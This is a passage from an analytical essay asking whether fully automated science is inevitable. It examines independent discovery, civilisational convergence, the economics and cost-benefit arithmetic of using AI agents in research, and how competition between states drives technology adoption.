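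Togelius could answer that the cure would come either way, a few years earlier or later, whereas people would lose science for good. How persuasive this is depends on how much weight one gives future generations' chance to do research, compared with the lives of people who are ill now.

The number of lives lost by keeping scientists also depends on what one compares strong automation with. Togelius is in favour of AI tools that make researchers more productive, so the four years in the example have to be the gain over scientists with very good tools. If such scientists would find the cure only six months later than machines alone, the loss falls from two million lives to 250,000. That is still a terrible loss, but the panellist left out the option of getting most of the speed while keeping the scientists.

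*Automating science* (2026), an essay by a researcher at the Centre de biophysique moléculaire in France, is more sceptical about faster cures. Its author has seen no credible path from language models to quicker cancer treatments, partly because clinical trials take so long. This is too dismissive, since AI could help researchers avoid trials that would fail. The author also says that nobody proposes to automate science completely, but Barnett and colleagues do, and according to Togelius, the NeurIPS panel did too.

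### Whether scientists are only defending their jobs

Scientists are a small part of the population, and they enjoy their work. Critics suspect that scientists who defend human science are protecting their own occupation, and that this will slow progress for everyone else. The economist Joshua Gans comes close to saying so in *The Mathematicians are struggling* (2026). He writes that mathematicians chose the Millennium problems, attached the prizes and never excluded computers, and that they objected only after a machine had solved one. When Grigori Perelman solved another in 2002, they awarded him a Fields Medal. Gans adds that anyone who would benefit from working on a solved problem can still do so.

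A story Gowers tells about his childhood partly supports this. When he was about 11, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, starting with cubes. He failed, but he discovered a pattern in the differences between successive powers, which later helped him understand polynomials. Euler had proved the case of cubes more than two hundred years earlier, so Gowers learned a great deal from a problem someone else had already solved. But he didn't know it had been solved, and he might not have spent those happy hours on it if he had.

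Timothy Nguyen, the other critic in Proofs and Prompts, compares mathematics to navigation. Finding a ship's longitude was once a major scientific challenge, but satellites now do it and nobody mourns the lost skill. Nguyen works on AI at Google DeepMind, so people on both sides of this argument have interests at stake.

Arguments that protect a profession can still be right. Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, argues that understanding and usefulness can't be separated, because people who don't understand a subject can't work out what they need to know and so ask for the wrong answers. *Automating science* raises the concern that if machines did all future research, there would be no human scientists within a few decades, and our grandchildren would have no expert to tell them whether the machines were reliable.

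These arguments give people outside science a reason to want human scientists. Cohn's argument has less force under strong automation, because machines would need no help choosing research questions. It works better as a reason to doubt that strong automation is close. The argument about trust still holds under strong automation, because a patient may reasonably want a second opinion from someone independent of the machine's owners, even if the machine is right.

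If most scientists want to keep their work, automating it would go against their wishes, even if those wishes are self-interested. But scientists can't speak for patients or for the taxpayers who fund them. *Automating science* notes that governments pay for research to support economic growth and policy decisions, while individual researchers are still largely driven by curiosity. The people who pay for research might therefore be content to have machines do it.

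### Whose wishes automated science would override

Polls agree that American adults, including many in both main parties, would prefer AI to develop more slowly, though most respondents have probably not thought hard about what they would give up. Thousands of mathematicians want to keep a human role in their subject, which is good evidence about mathematics but only suggestive about chemistry or medicine. Togelius opposes strong automation even if that delays a cure for cancer. Neither the polls on pace nor the mathematicians' statement shows that many people would agree with him.

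The inevitability argument is therefore stronger if it rests on the claim that competition is pushing people along faster than they want than if it rests on the claim that they oppose automated science. Many of the same people might accept research without scientists if it brought treatments years sooner. Strong automation could then come about with their consent, and competition would not be needed to explain it.

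## Whether inventions arrive once their prerequisites exist

The arrival premise is that once the prerequisites for automated science exist, somebody will soon invent it. The main evidence is that people often invent the same thing independently at about the same time.

### Inventing the same thing twice

*Are Inventions Inevitable?* (Ogburn and Thomas, 1922) contains the best-known list of inventions and discoveries made independently by more than one person, with 148 entries. At least six men claimed to have been the first to run a railway on electricity, and Ogburn and Thomas, both sociologists, asked whether the electric railway was inevitable once railways and electric motors existed. They thought that an invention whose preconditions exist doesn't depend on any one inventor.

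Barnett and colleagues add three cases. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France both worked out how to make aluminium by dissolving its oxide in molten cryolite and passing a current through the solution. Hans von Ohain in Germany and Frank Whittle in Britain first ran their jet engines within about a month of each other in 1937. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876.

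Barnett and colleagues also quote the sociologist Robert Merton, who considered multiple discovery the normal pattern and thought that discoveries made only once needed explaining. But Merton (1963) wrote in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and an appreciable number of investigators are concentrating on the problem. The arrival premise leaves out the condition about investigators.

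Famous cases don't show how common duplication is. *How common is independent discovery?*, by the economist Matt Clancy, reviews several attempts to measure it. Structural biologists, who work out the shapes of proteins, deposit their results confidentially in a shared database before publishing, so researchers can see when two teams were working on the same protein. This happened for 2.9% of proteins between 1999 and 2017. Disputes at the US patent office over who invented something first suggest a rate of only about 0.02% of patents.

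Kevin Kelly, a technology writer who believes the broad course of technology is inevitable, puts more weight on what scientists say about themselves. In *Convergence*, a chapter of his book *What Technology Wants*, he cites a survey in which over 60% of American scientists said somebody had beaten them to a result at least once. Clancy uses the same survey to estimate that the risk for any one project was about 2.5%. The two figures are compatible because someone who does 40 projects with a 2.5% risk each has a 64% chance of being beaten at least once.

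Kelly objects that counts like Clancy's miss a lot of duplication, because people abandon work when they learn that others are ahead. The mathematician Jacques Hadamard wrote that he had dropped a set of questions after seeing several others pursuing the same line of research. A count of co-discoverers would leave him out, though he might have become one if he had continued.

### What chance would produce

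Suppose a science has many possible discoveries, and each successful attempt makes one of them at random. Some discoveries will be made several times and others not at all. If there are on average λ successful attempts per possible discovery, the share of discoveries made exactly *k* times is λ^*k* · e^(−λ) / *k*!, which is a Poisson distribution.

| Average successful attempts | Nobody makes the discovery | Made once | Made twice or more |
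|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 9% | under 1% |
| 1 | 37% | 37% | 26% |
| 2 | 14% | 27% | 59% |
| 5 | under 1% | 3% | 96% |

With an average of one discoverer per possible discovery, people miss 37% of the possible discoveries in the period. Of the discoveries they do make, 42% have more than one discoverer. A historian could therefore compile a long list of simultaneous discoveries even though people missed more than a third of the possible ones. With an average of five, people miss under 1%, and nearly everything they discover has more than one discoverer.

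The historian of science Derek de Solla Price suggested this Poisson model, and the psychologist Dean Simonton tested it. In *Select Publication Abstracts*, Simonton reports that it predicts almost all the variation in the lists compiled by Merton and by Ogburn and Thomas. The model also implies that people missed over a third of possible discoveries, which corresponds to an average of about one discoverer per possible discovery. Simonton concluded that scientific and technical progress is largely indeterminate, and that luck was too important for either the "great genius" theory or social determinism to be right.

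Kelly cites Simonton's work in support of inevitability. He says that Simonton had 1,546 cases, though others put the number at 1,434, and that the good fit shows it is essentially random who discovers what. If so, inventors are interchangeable, but that doesn't make any invention inevitable. It may be that nobody makes it, just as a lottery can have no winner in a given week.

Simonton's estimate of the missed discoveries is less secure than his fit. The lists contain only discoveries that at least two people made, so he had to extrapolate to those that nobody made. There is also more recent evidence against the fit. Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, searched over 40 million papers for influential ones that had displaced an older paper, meaning that later authors cited the new paper without the old one. They treated papers that displaced the same predecessor as multiple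 discoveries. A few predecessors had far more successors than expected under a Poisson distribution, and Li and colleagues found the same long tail in Merton's and Simonton's data.

Li and colleagues still think Merton was right about inevitability, but a long tail doesn't show this, because two papers can displace the same predecessor without reporting the same discovery. The measure can also miss a simultaneous discovery completely if one of the discoverers cites the other, according to *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025).

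If the long tail is real, researchers probably cluster on some problems and neglect others, and clustering leaves more undiscovered. Suppose half of all possible discoveries get an average of 0.1 successful attempts each and the other half get 1.9. The overall average is still one, but people miss 53% of the discoveries, compared with 37% if every discovery had the same average. The increase comes entirely from the neglected half.

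### How many people are trying

Attempts cluster on problems that look important. In the protein data that Clancy reviews, the most popular group of proteins attracted almost 50 times as many submissions as the typical group. He also considers what would happen if a scientist dropped an idea. If somebody else has a 2–3% chance of publishing it each year, there is a 54–67% chance that nobody will have done so after twenty years. If the yearly chance is 10%, that falls to 12%. Clancy concludes that the "main trunk" of knowledge is fairly robust but that the branches and twigs could easily have been different. He worries most about ideas whose importance nobody sees in advance, since few people look for them.

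OpenAI has announced a date for its automated researcher, and several of the world's richest companies are working on the same problem. The premise that inventions arrive once their prerequisites exist is therefore more plausible for automated science than for inventions in general. If strong automation is technically possible, it would be surprising if only one group could ever find it.

That "if" is necessary because λ counts only successful attempts. Alchemists tried for centuries to turn lead into gold, but chemical reactions can't do that, so the number of alchemists made no difference. The reason to think that machines will be able to do research alone is their recent progress at research, and evidence about inventions such as the telephone can't replace it.

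An invention may be inevitable even if its design is not. Kelly thinks this was true of the electric light bulb. He cites a history that lists 23 people who invented incandescent bulbs before Edison, using different filaments, wires and bases. Barnett and colleagues make the stronger claim that humanity will develop its technologies in roughly the same way whatever it chooses. If Kelly is right, machines capable of research might be inevitable, but people could still choose whether to build them to work with scientists or without them.

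Not everyone who makes a discovery uses it. During the Second World War, six teams in France, Germany, the Soviet Union and the United States separately found the four-factor formula, which engineers use to work out how much material a nuclear chain reaction needs. Kelly takes this as strong evidence that the formula was inevitable. But four teams treated it only as theory, two used it in their experiments, and one of those two built a bomb.

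The transistor is a peacetime example. In *Progression of the Inevitable*, an earlier version of the chapter, Kelly describes how two German physicists at a Westinghouse laboratory in Paris invented a transistor two months after Bell Labs did. Westinghouse saw no market for it in France and closed the laboratory.

### Civilisations that developed apart

Comparing societies that had no contact is the closest thing to rerunning history. Barnett and colleagues point out that when Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs and the Spanish had been separated for over 10,000 years, yet both had irrigation, cities laid out on grids, a concept of zero, currency, tax officials and a hereditary nobility.

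Kelly tried to measure this kind of convergence. The archaeologist John Troeng had catalogued 53 prehistoric innovations that arose separately in Africa, western Eurasia, and east Asia and Australia. With a statistician's help, Kelly compared the order of the innovations in each region and found a correlation of 0.93 between the three regions, where 1 would be a perfect match. Some of the similarity is unsurprising, since nobody can make textiles before learning to sew. But pottery also came before metalworking in all three regions, and rock art before sewing, for no obvious reason.

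This is good evidence that shared inventions tend to come in a similar order, but poor evidence that societies invent the same things, because Troeng's catalogue leaves out anything that wasn't invented in all three regions. Kelly added the Americas and found that only 22 of the 53 innovations had arisen there independently, though the first migrants may have brought some of the others with them.

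The most familiar counterexample is the Aztecs, who had wheels on toys but no carts. Drago adds that the Maya built paved causeways, one of them more than sixty miles long, and that the Incas had llamas but loaded goods onto the animals' backs. So Mesoamericans had wheels, roads and a great deal to carry, but still had no carts when the Spanish arrived. Whatever the reason, it is hard to argue that carts follow soon after wheels.

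The hourglass was also very late. An essay in the magazine Asterisk, by the maker of an online "tech tree" of over 1,550 inventions, notes that the Egyptians had water clocks at least 3,500 years ago and that people in the Middle East were blowing glass about 2,000 years ago. The earliest evidence of an hourglass is an Italian painting from 1338, about 1,300 years after glassblowing, the last obvious prerequisite, and a few decades after Europeans had built mechanical clocks. The hourglass may have needed something else that nobody has listed, but the same explanation could be given for a gap of any length.

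Drago's other examples are weaker, because in both cases somebody did invent the technology. The Greeks built a geared astronomical calculator in the second century BC, and nobody made anything as complex again until at least the fourteenth century AD. The Romans made a concrete whose recipe was lost for nearly two thousand years. These examples show that societies can lose a technology and take many centuries to recover it.

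Maas, writing as criticalmaas in *No True Scotland*, argues against dismissing all of this as ancient history. His own cases of divergence include Polynesian navigators' stick charts and Cahokia, a large, hierarchical society in North America that had no writing. He warns that if we count only societies with monuments, armies and roads as real civilisations, it is circular to conclude that all civilisations converge on these things. Barnett and colleagues cannot easily dismiss his cases as premodern, since their own argument relies on the Aztecs.

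Maas also points out that the surviving record is biased. In the second century the Kushan built wooden towers at least 400 feet tall in what is now Peshawar. Lightning repeatedly set them on fire, and nothing is left. Stone buildings survive, so the record overrepresents societies that built in stone, which look more alike than the full range of societies did. Every list of inventions has a more basic bias, because it can't include useful things that no one ever thought of.

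Still, most of these examples come from societies with small populations and few full-time inventors, where the average number of attempts was low. The Poisson model predicts long gaps and missed inventions in those societies, but far fewer where thousands of well-funded researchers pursue the same goal. The hourglass example is therefore weak evidence about research at OpenAI.

Modern scientific communities can also diverge when they lose touch. Clancy reports that scientists' citations of work from enemy countries fell by 85% after the First World War began, and that the topics studied on the two sides drifted further apart each year until the war ended. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union both had excellent mathematicians, but the Soviets developed whole subfields that Americans largely neglected. The American mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on a problem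 for 20 years, and had asked everyone in the United States who might know the answer, before a Soviet colleague introduced him to a body of work on such problems.

### When rivals are not independent

AI systems now make simultaneous discoveries too. On November 23, 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026). The theorem means that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent of a square table of numbers grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size, unlike the number needed for the closely related determinant. The problem had been open since the late 1970s.

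OpenAI and Anthropic are far from independent, which weakens the comparison with Bell and Gray. Several of Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI. Both companies build large language models on the design that Google published, and both test their systems on famous mathematical problems. The timing is also less surprising than it seems, because a company with a finished proof has good reason to publish it on the same day as a rival.

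What we can infer from several successes depends on whether they are independent. If five teams each have a 50% chance of solving a problem, and their chances are independent, all five will fail only about 3% of the time. If they all rely on one method that works for everyone or for no one, all five will fail 50% of the time. In that case, five successes are hardly better than one as evidence that the problem would have been solved without the method.

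Historical cases of apparently independent discovery also involved shared knowledge. Li and colleagues describe Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling as having proposed the double helix independently, but James Watson and Francis Crick had used Franklin's data to build their model. The wartime nuclear teams kept secrets from one another, but they had learned the same physics from the same journals before the war.

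Mathematicians had failed for more than forty years to prove VP ≠ VNP before two companies did so at almost the same time, so stopping one company would not have prevented a proof. The most likely explanation is that the tool they share had become good enough. The proofs then came quickly, which fits well with the premise that inventions arrive once their prerequisites exist, but this leaves open whether the tool itself had to arrive when it did.

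### Whether AI itself had to arrive now

Drago thinks it didn't, because it depended on unprofitable choices such as Google's publication of its design and the billion-dollar donation that started OpenAI. He compares them to the Apollo programme, in which a government paid for technology that the market would not have produced for decades. As evidence that these choices sped up progress, he says experts' estimates of the time until general AI have shrunk tenfold since 2020.

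Shrinking estimates show that progress surprised the experts, but not which decisions caused it or what would have happened without them. Clancy's arithmetic gives a rough idea of how much Drago has to assume. Losing a single idea would delay progress by more than twenty years only if the chance of somebody else finding it were about 3% a year, which is roughly the rate for an ordinary paper. At 10% a year, there would be an even chance of a replacement within seven years. The ideas behind language models were surely more sought-after than an ordinary paper, so a delay of several years is more plausible than one of several decades.

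Drago's case is stronger on money. Training a large model costs so much that an idea may be widely known for years before anyone can afford to test it, and in 2015 few investors would have paid to test this one. But Google, like OpenAI, might have paid for the test. In 2014 it had bought DeepMind, which was already trying to build general AI.

Barnett and colleagues argue the other side, citing how soon GPT-4 followed the computing power it needed. But they use Nvidia's revenue to infer when that computing power became available. That revenue depends on what customers decide to buy, and some bought chips because they already believed in AI. The computing power was partly a result of the choices Drago describes, so the short gap can't show that those choices made no difference.

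So AI probably could have arrived some years later than it did. This matters less for the future than Drago suggests. When only a few people believed in a technology, one donation or one published paper could considerably change when it arrived. Now that many companies and several governments are pursuing automated research, if any one of them gave up, the others would probably still succeed.

Automated science might not arrive if all its developers gave up together, which is easier to imagine because they are not independent of one another. They buy similar chips, raise money from overlapping groups of investors and rely on the same basic methods, so a technical dead end or a collapse in funding would affect most of them at once. How long so many of them keep trying depends largely on how much they expect to gain.

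## How strong the economic incentive to automate research is

A company that automates a warehouse keeps what it saves on wages, but whoever makes a discovery usually gets only a small part of what it is worth. Automating research might therefore pay badly. That would weaken the advantage premise, the claim that automating research brings a large gain.

### Why markets underpay for discovery

Suppose a company finds a way to make a common plastic at a lower temperature, which cuts its energy bills. Rivals read the patent and look for ways around it. Some of the company's chemists take what they know to other firms. Competition gradually forces down the price, and customers end up with most of the saving. Economists call the company's own gain the private return and the total gain to society the social return. The part that goes to others is a spillover. Because companies ignore spillovers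 when they set their research budgets, they do less research than would be best for society.

In the best-known estimate of the gap, the Yale economist William Nordhaus calculated that innovators capture about 2.2% of the total social surplus from their innovations, a figure cited by ITIF, an American think tank. Nordhaus published the estimate in 2004, using data on American businesses outside farming from 1948 to 2001.

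Nordhaus's 2.2% counts only profits above the normal return on an investment, so a company that recovers its research budget with ordinary interest captures nothing by his measure. The figure therefore does not mean that a dollar of research earns two cents. It is also an average over everything that raises productivity, including better-organised shops. A patented drug probably earns its owner a much larger share, while a theorem, which nobody can patent, earns its discoverer almost nothing.

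Nordhaus's estimate also doesn't measure what a company would gain by doing its existing research more cheaply. Suppose a company's laboratory costs $10 million a year. Spillovers may keep the company from spending $20 million, but if AI agents let the laboratory produce the same results for $7 million, the company keeps the whole $3 million, at least until its rivals make the same saving.

Spillovers matter more when the company considers a new project. The company will turn down a project that would cost $10 million and earn it $6 million, even if society would gain $100 million. If automation halves the cost to $5 million, the company will go ahead. Automation could therefore lead companies to do some of the research that markets now neglect, although a project that earns its owner nothing will still need public or charitable funding.

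### The case that most of the money is elsewhere

In 2025, Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* challenged the common view among AI executives that AI will change the economy mainly through science. Matthew Barnett and Ege Erdil wrote it shortly before they helped found Mechanize. They now call full automation inevitable, but they also think most of the profits will come from outside research.

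Barnett and Erdil start with American growth between 1988 and 2022, when output per hour of work rose by about 1.9% a year. Research by private companies contributed roughly 0.2 percentage points of that, and publicly funded research about the same, so research accounts for only about a fifth of the growth. About half came from giving each worker more machines and buildings, and much of the rest from things such as better management and learning on the job. The United States also spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on labour for research. They conclude that anyone who wants to create the most value should automate ordinary work, because the economy pays most for it.

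Barnett and Erdil add that a scientist's job is harder to automate than it looks. An American occupational survey lists 14 tasks for medical scientists, and they judged that only six, such as writing papers and grant applications, need nothing beyond abstract reasoning. Only one of the five most important tasks was among those six. The other four included handling toxic materials and preparing tissue samples. By the time machines can do all of this, Barnett and Erdil expect them to have taken over a large share of more routine jobs.

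They acknowledge that the growth figures may understate what research contributes. But even if research drives all the growth that extra labour and capital can't explain, they calculate that a 10% increase in research spending raises output by about 3%, compared with about 6% for a 10% increase in labour. They also agree that a technology that automated all research and did nothing else would probably add at least a few percentage points to yearly growth.

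This is a good argument about where most of the money is, but automating research can still be very profitable even if automating other work is more so. American companies spend about $1 trillion a year on research, so a saving of one tenth would be worth $100 billion a year. A company that can automate both its call centre and its laboratory has no reason to choose between them unless it can't get enough chips for both. There are also three reasons to think the pressure to automate research is greater than its share of past growth suggests.

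### AI research pays its owner

A company that finds a better way to train AI models can keep the method secret, sell the better model within months and use it to look for the next improvement. It can get most of the value without first obtaining a patent or running a clinical trial.

OpenAI behaves as if automating research were worth a great deal. According to OpenAI, in mid-August 2026 its median researcher used agents that would have cost more than $600 a day at list prices, and the top tenth of users more than $7,000. By October the median had roughly quadrupled, which is consistent with Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the heaviest users reached $23,000 a day. List prices overstate what OpenAI pays to run its own models, but chips that serve its researchers can't serve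 its customers at the same time.

Research chips also rarely sit idle. In August OpenAI restricted research on its Astra model for security reasons, and Astra-class models' use of computing power fell by 59.2% in a week. Researchers moved other models onto the freed chips, which made up for about 85% of the drop.

Even in AI, the owner's advantage fades. Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that when a level of performance first becomes available, its price falls by about 66% in a quarter. They suggest that companies can charge a premium for a new capability only briefly, before competition and better technology bring the price down. So customers also benefit from improvements in AI, and an AI company has to keep improving its models to keep earning the premium.

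Barnett and Erdil doubt that automated AI research would keep speeding itself up for long, because researchers need computing power to test their ideas. How much this limits progress depends on how easily researchers and computing power can replace each other. In American manufacturing, economists put the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital at about 0.7, and any value below 1 means that a shortage of either eventually limits output. If the same value applied to researchers and computing power, and both mattered equally at the start, even an unlimited supply of researchers would raise output only about fivefold (2^(0.7/0.3) ≈ 5). Nobody has a good estimate for AI research. Coordination may be another limit. According to the economist Phil Trammell, whose argument Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* summarises, a million virtual researchers are useful only if someone can divide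 the work among them and combine the results.

These limits make it less likely that progress would accelerate without end, but they hardly weaken the incentive to automate, because even a fivefold gain would be worth a great deal of money to the first company to achieve it.

### Science as a by-product

Science doesn't have to pay for the development of its own AI tools, because it can use tools built for other work. OpenAI built Codex for software developers, but Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that its active users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, and fastest outside software development. At OpenAI, the median employee in a legal role produced 13 times as much text with the company's AI tools in June 2026 as in November 2025, and the median researcher more than 50 times as much. These figures measure the volume of text, much of which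 may be worth little, but they show one general tool spreading through very different kinds of work.

Once such a tool exists, an ecologist can use it for the price of the computing, even though ecology could never have paid for its development. Barnett and Erdil's own argument supports this. If AI has to master most ordinary jobs before it can do a scientist's, then the revenue from those jobs will already have paid for the development of AI that can do science.

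But the research tools that come as a by-product of commercial automation are mostly software, such as agents that write contracts and can also draft grant applications. Robots that pack boxes can't yet prepare tissue samples. Someone has to pay to adapt them, and a small field may not offer enough customers to justify the expense.

### Why states pay

A government can gain from discoveries that no company could sell. It collects taxes when knowledge spreads among its own firms, and it may want a weapon, a secure supply of some material or the prestige of being first. Public money pays for only about a quarter of American research, including much of the research that earns private funders the least.

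On November 24, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order launching the Genesis Mission. He told the Department of Energy to combine federal scientific data and the national laboratories' supercomputers in one platform, with AI agents that test hypotheses and automate research workflows. He also gave the department 240 days to review which of its laboratories could let AI direct robotic experiments. In the order, Trump compared the mission to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition and wrote that America was in "a race for global technology dominance".

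China's State Council had published a comparable plan, "AI Plus", three months earlier. It covers the whole economy, but science comes first among its six areas. The council wants large models built for science, AI upgrades to major research facilities and faster progress towards fundamental discoveries.

Both governments clearly want AI in their laboratories, and neither needs to expect a profit from it. Their plans are weaker evidence of how much they will spend, since a president can't appropriate money by executive order. The plans are also compatible with weak automation. The Department of Energy's goal for Genesis is to double the productivity of American research within a decade, and it could meet that goal with scientists still in charge. A government that wants prestige may even prefer to have a scientist it can present to the public.

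### One laboratory's decision

Most decisions to automate are much smaller than these. For example, a laboratory might choose between giving a task to a researcher and letting an agent try it first. Using invented prices, the researcher's time for the task costs $300, an attempt by the agent costs $20, and checking the result costs $50. If the agent fails, the researcher does the task herself.

Trying the agent first costs $20 for the attempt and $50 for the check, plus the researcher's $300 if the agent fails. At the 46% success rate that OpenAI estimated for tasks of two to four hours, the expected cost is 20 + 50 + 0.54 × 300 = $232. The laboratory saves an average of $68 a task, even though the agent fails more often than it succeeds. It breaks even at a success rate of 70/300, or about 23%.

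| Attempt | Check | Expected cost at 46% success | Success rate needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | $50 | $232 | 23% |
| Free | $50 | $212 | 17% |
| $20 | $150 | $332 | 57% |

If checking takes three times as long, the agent becomes a bad investment even if its success rate stays the same. Slow checking is common in science. A programmer can often test code in seconds, but a chemist who wants to know whether a powder is a new material may have to make it again and measure it with a different instrument.

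These figures assume that the check catches every error. Suppose instead that it misses one bad result in ten, so that 5.4% of all tasks end in an unnoticed error. The laboratory saves money at first because the researcher doesn't redo these tasks, but it loses money later when somebody builds on the mistake. With a $50 check, trying the agent first is still worthwhile if an unnoticed error costs less than about $1,560 on average. If each one ruins $5,000 of later experiments, the expected cost rises to $486 a task. The researcher makes mistakes too, so the real comparison is somewhat more favorable to the agent, but a laboratory can't decide whether to use one from an average success rate alone.

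At the same prices, removing the person would save money if errors cost little enough. Checking and redoing work accounts for $212 of the $232, assuming the researcher does both. A laboratory that accepted every result unchecked would pay $20 plus the cost of the errors. At a 46% success rate, this is cheaper than perfect checking only if each error costs less than about $390. At 95%, the limit rises to $1,300. Better agents therefore make it attractive to skip checking on more tasks, though not on those where one mistake could spoil a year's work.

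### How fast AI is getting cheaper

Roodman and Bye found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests covering mathematics, science and games of skill fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could answer 75% of a set of PhD-level science questions correctly at an average of 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question. The decline slows with time after a score is first reached, but two years later the cost is still falling by about 32% a quarter.

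In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) used the posted prices of 3,208 models and reached a very different result. Adjusted for quality, prices fell by 0.73 log points a year, which means they roughly halved each year. But the price per completed task stopped falling, because newer models that reason at length use more text for each task. The 0.73 estimate also depends on the choice of tests, and leaving out those whose questions may have leaked into the models' training changes it by 0.49 log points a year.

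Roodman and Bye track the cheapest model that can reach a fixed score, while Zhu's figure per task reflects how much more text newer models use. A laboratory that needs only what the best model could do in early 2025 can now get it for almost nothing. A laboratory that always gives its hardest problems to the newest model may pay as much per task as it did last year, but get better work. One reader objected under Roodman and Bye's article that some of today's prices may be artificially low because investors have been covering AI companies' losses.

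Who is right makes little difference to the invented laboratory. A 13-fold fall in the price of computing would cut the cost of the agent's attempt from $20 to about $1.50, saving about $18 a task. Raising the success rate from 46% to 52% would save just as much. The cost of checking the machine's results is what holds automation back when computing is already cheap compared with the scientist's time.

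### What limits the gain

Even if AI made thinking instant and free, a trial would take just as long, and instruments, materials and technicians would cost just as much. AI could reduce those costs only by helping laboratories choose better experiments, so that they need fewer.

Drug companies have the most to gain from choosing better drugs to test. ITIF points out that only 13.8% of the drugs that enter clinical trials win approval in the United States, so a successful drug has to earn enough to pay for the failures too. At that rate, a company tests about seven drugs for each one it can sell. If AI helped it pick better candidates and the rate rose to 20%, it would test five. Its spending would fall by a smaller proportion, because many drugs fail before the largest and most expensive trials. But patents usually last 20 years from filing, so each year cut from development can also give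 the company another year of sales without competition.

AI that produced more candidates of the same quality would help much less, because the company would still have to test them in people and regulators would still want to see the results.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that the economic effects of AI depend on how quickly organisations adopt it, and that adoption takes much longer than invention. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they had redesigned their buildings and working practices, which took decades. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. In 2026, Johnston and colleagues found that nearly everyone at OpenAI used its coding agent, while use elsewhere was lower and more uneven. OpenAI's staff know the tool unusually well and work on problems that suit it, so other laboratories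 may take years to catch up.

Slow adoption delays the economic gain from automating research but doesn't remove it. A hospital that takes fifteen years to trust an automated research system still has a reason to want one. The delay matters to the argument that automated science is inevitable mainly because it gives people time to write rules before everyone depends on these systems.

### Where the pressure is strong and where it is weak

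The economic incentive to automate research is strongest in AI and in related work on software and chips. In these fields, whoever owns the results keeps much of the gain, a computer can run many of the tests, and a better product can be on sale within months. The incentive is also strong in military research and code-breaking, where a government may pay almost any price for a result its rivals lack.

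Drug companies have good reason to automate the search for candidates and the analysis of data, but they are much less likely to save money on the trials themselves. Materials research is similar, since a better battery could be very valuable but somebody has to make and test it.

Mathematics is unusual in that AI companies spend heavily on proving theorems even though a theorem earns almost nothing. They do it to show what their models can do, and proof checkers make some of the results easy to verify. The companies could spend less if solving famous problems stopped impressing customers and investors, but by then mathematicians would already have the tools.

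The economic incentive to automate is weak in archaeology, field ecology and studies that follow people's health for decades. Their results bring little profit, and much of their cost comes from digging, travelling and waiting. Scientists in these fields will probably use agents for statistics and writing because they are cheap, but there is little money to be made from replacing the people who do the fieldwork.

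Even strong economic pressure mostly favours weak automation. A company saves a lot by automating the first half of its researchers' work, but it may save very little by removing the last few people. Suppose an automated laboratory costs $50 million a year, including $500,000 for one scientist who decides what it should work on. Firing her would cut costs by 1%. If her judgment added more than $500,000 a year to the value of the results, the company would lose money by firing her, unless the machines often had to wait for her.

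## How competition can produce an outcome that every competitor dislikes

According to the competition premise, a company that would rather keep its scientists may still have to dismiss them if a rival does better without scientists. Selection could cause this without anyone planning ahead, if laboratories that automate grow and the others shrink or close. Strategy could also cause it, if each competitor automates because it expects the others to.

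### Selection between societies

The political scientist Allan Dafoe calls his version of the selection argument military–economic adaptationism. In his account, different groups live and use technology in different ways, and for a while each can do as it likes. Then one group adopts a technology that makes it richer or stronger, so that it can undersell or threaten its neighbours. The neighbours either adopt the technology too or lose resources to the first group. Eventually all the surviving societies use it, including those that never wanted it.

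Critics of determinism used to say that technology merely opens a door. In February 2025 Dafoe said on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, that military and economic competition then "forces us through" it.

Dafoe's main example is Japan, whose Tokugawa rulers restricted firearms and contact with foreigners for roughly two centuries. In 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry arrived with American steamships, demonstrated their cannon and demanded trade. About fifteen years of upheaval followed, and the government that emerged tried to learn everything it could from Western industry. Japan had been able to keep to its choice only until a stronger power decided to overturn it. Rob Wiblin, who was interviewing Dafoe, added that the sea had protected Japan, and that a country on the Asian steppe would have had much less freedom.

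Competitors don't have to fail for competition to change what they do. Aircraft designers test wings in a wind tunnel so that they can reject bad designs without crashing planes. Dafoe thinks governments do something similar when they imagine losing a war and modernise to avoid it. Since wars are rare, the theory depends on this foresight, but foresight also makes the theory harder to test, because a government that had to adopt a technology looks much like one that wrongly believed it had to.

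### Whether rivalry speeds up adoption

If Dafoe is right, countries should adopt technology faster when they have more to fear from one another. Milner and Solstad, in *Technological Change and the International System*, tested this on twenty technologies, including railways, telephones and tractors, in nearly 160 countries between 1820 and 2008. They measured adoption by the yearly growth in units per person. They measured rivalry by how far a few countries dominated the world's population, cities, armed forces, military spending, energy use, and iron and steel production, because they argue that a challenge from abroad is more likely when power is spread more evenly.

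In more than 80,000 observations, countries adopted technology faster when power was less concentrated. When concentration was one standard deviation lower, use per person grew by 5.6% a year instead of 4.26%, fast enough to double in about 12 years rather than 16. Changes in concentration also helped predict later changes in adoption, but not the reverse. That makes it less likely that technology drove the balance of power, though something else could have driven both.

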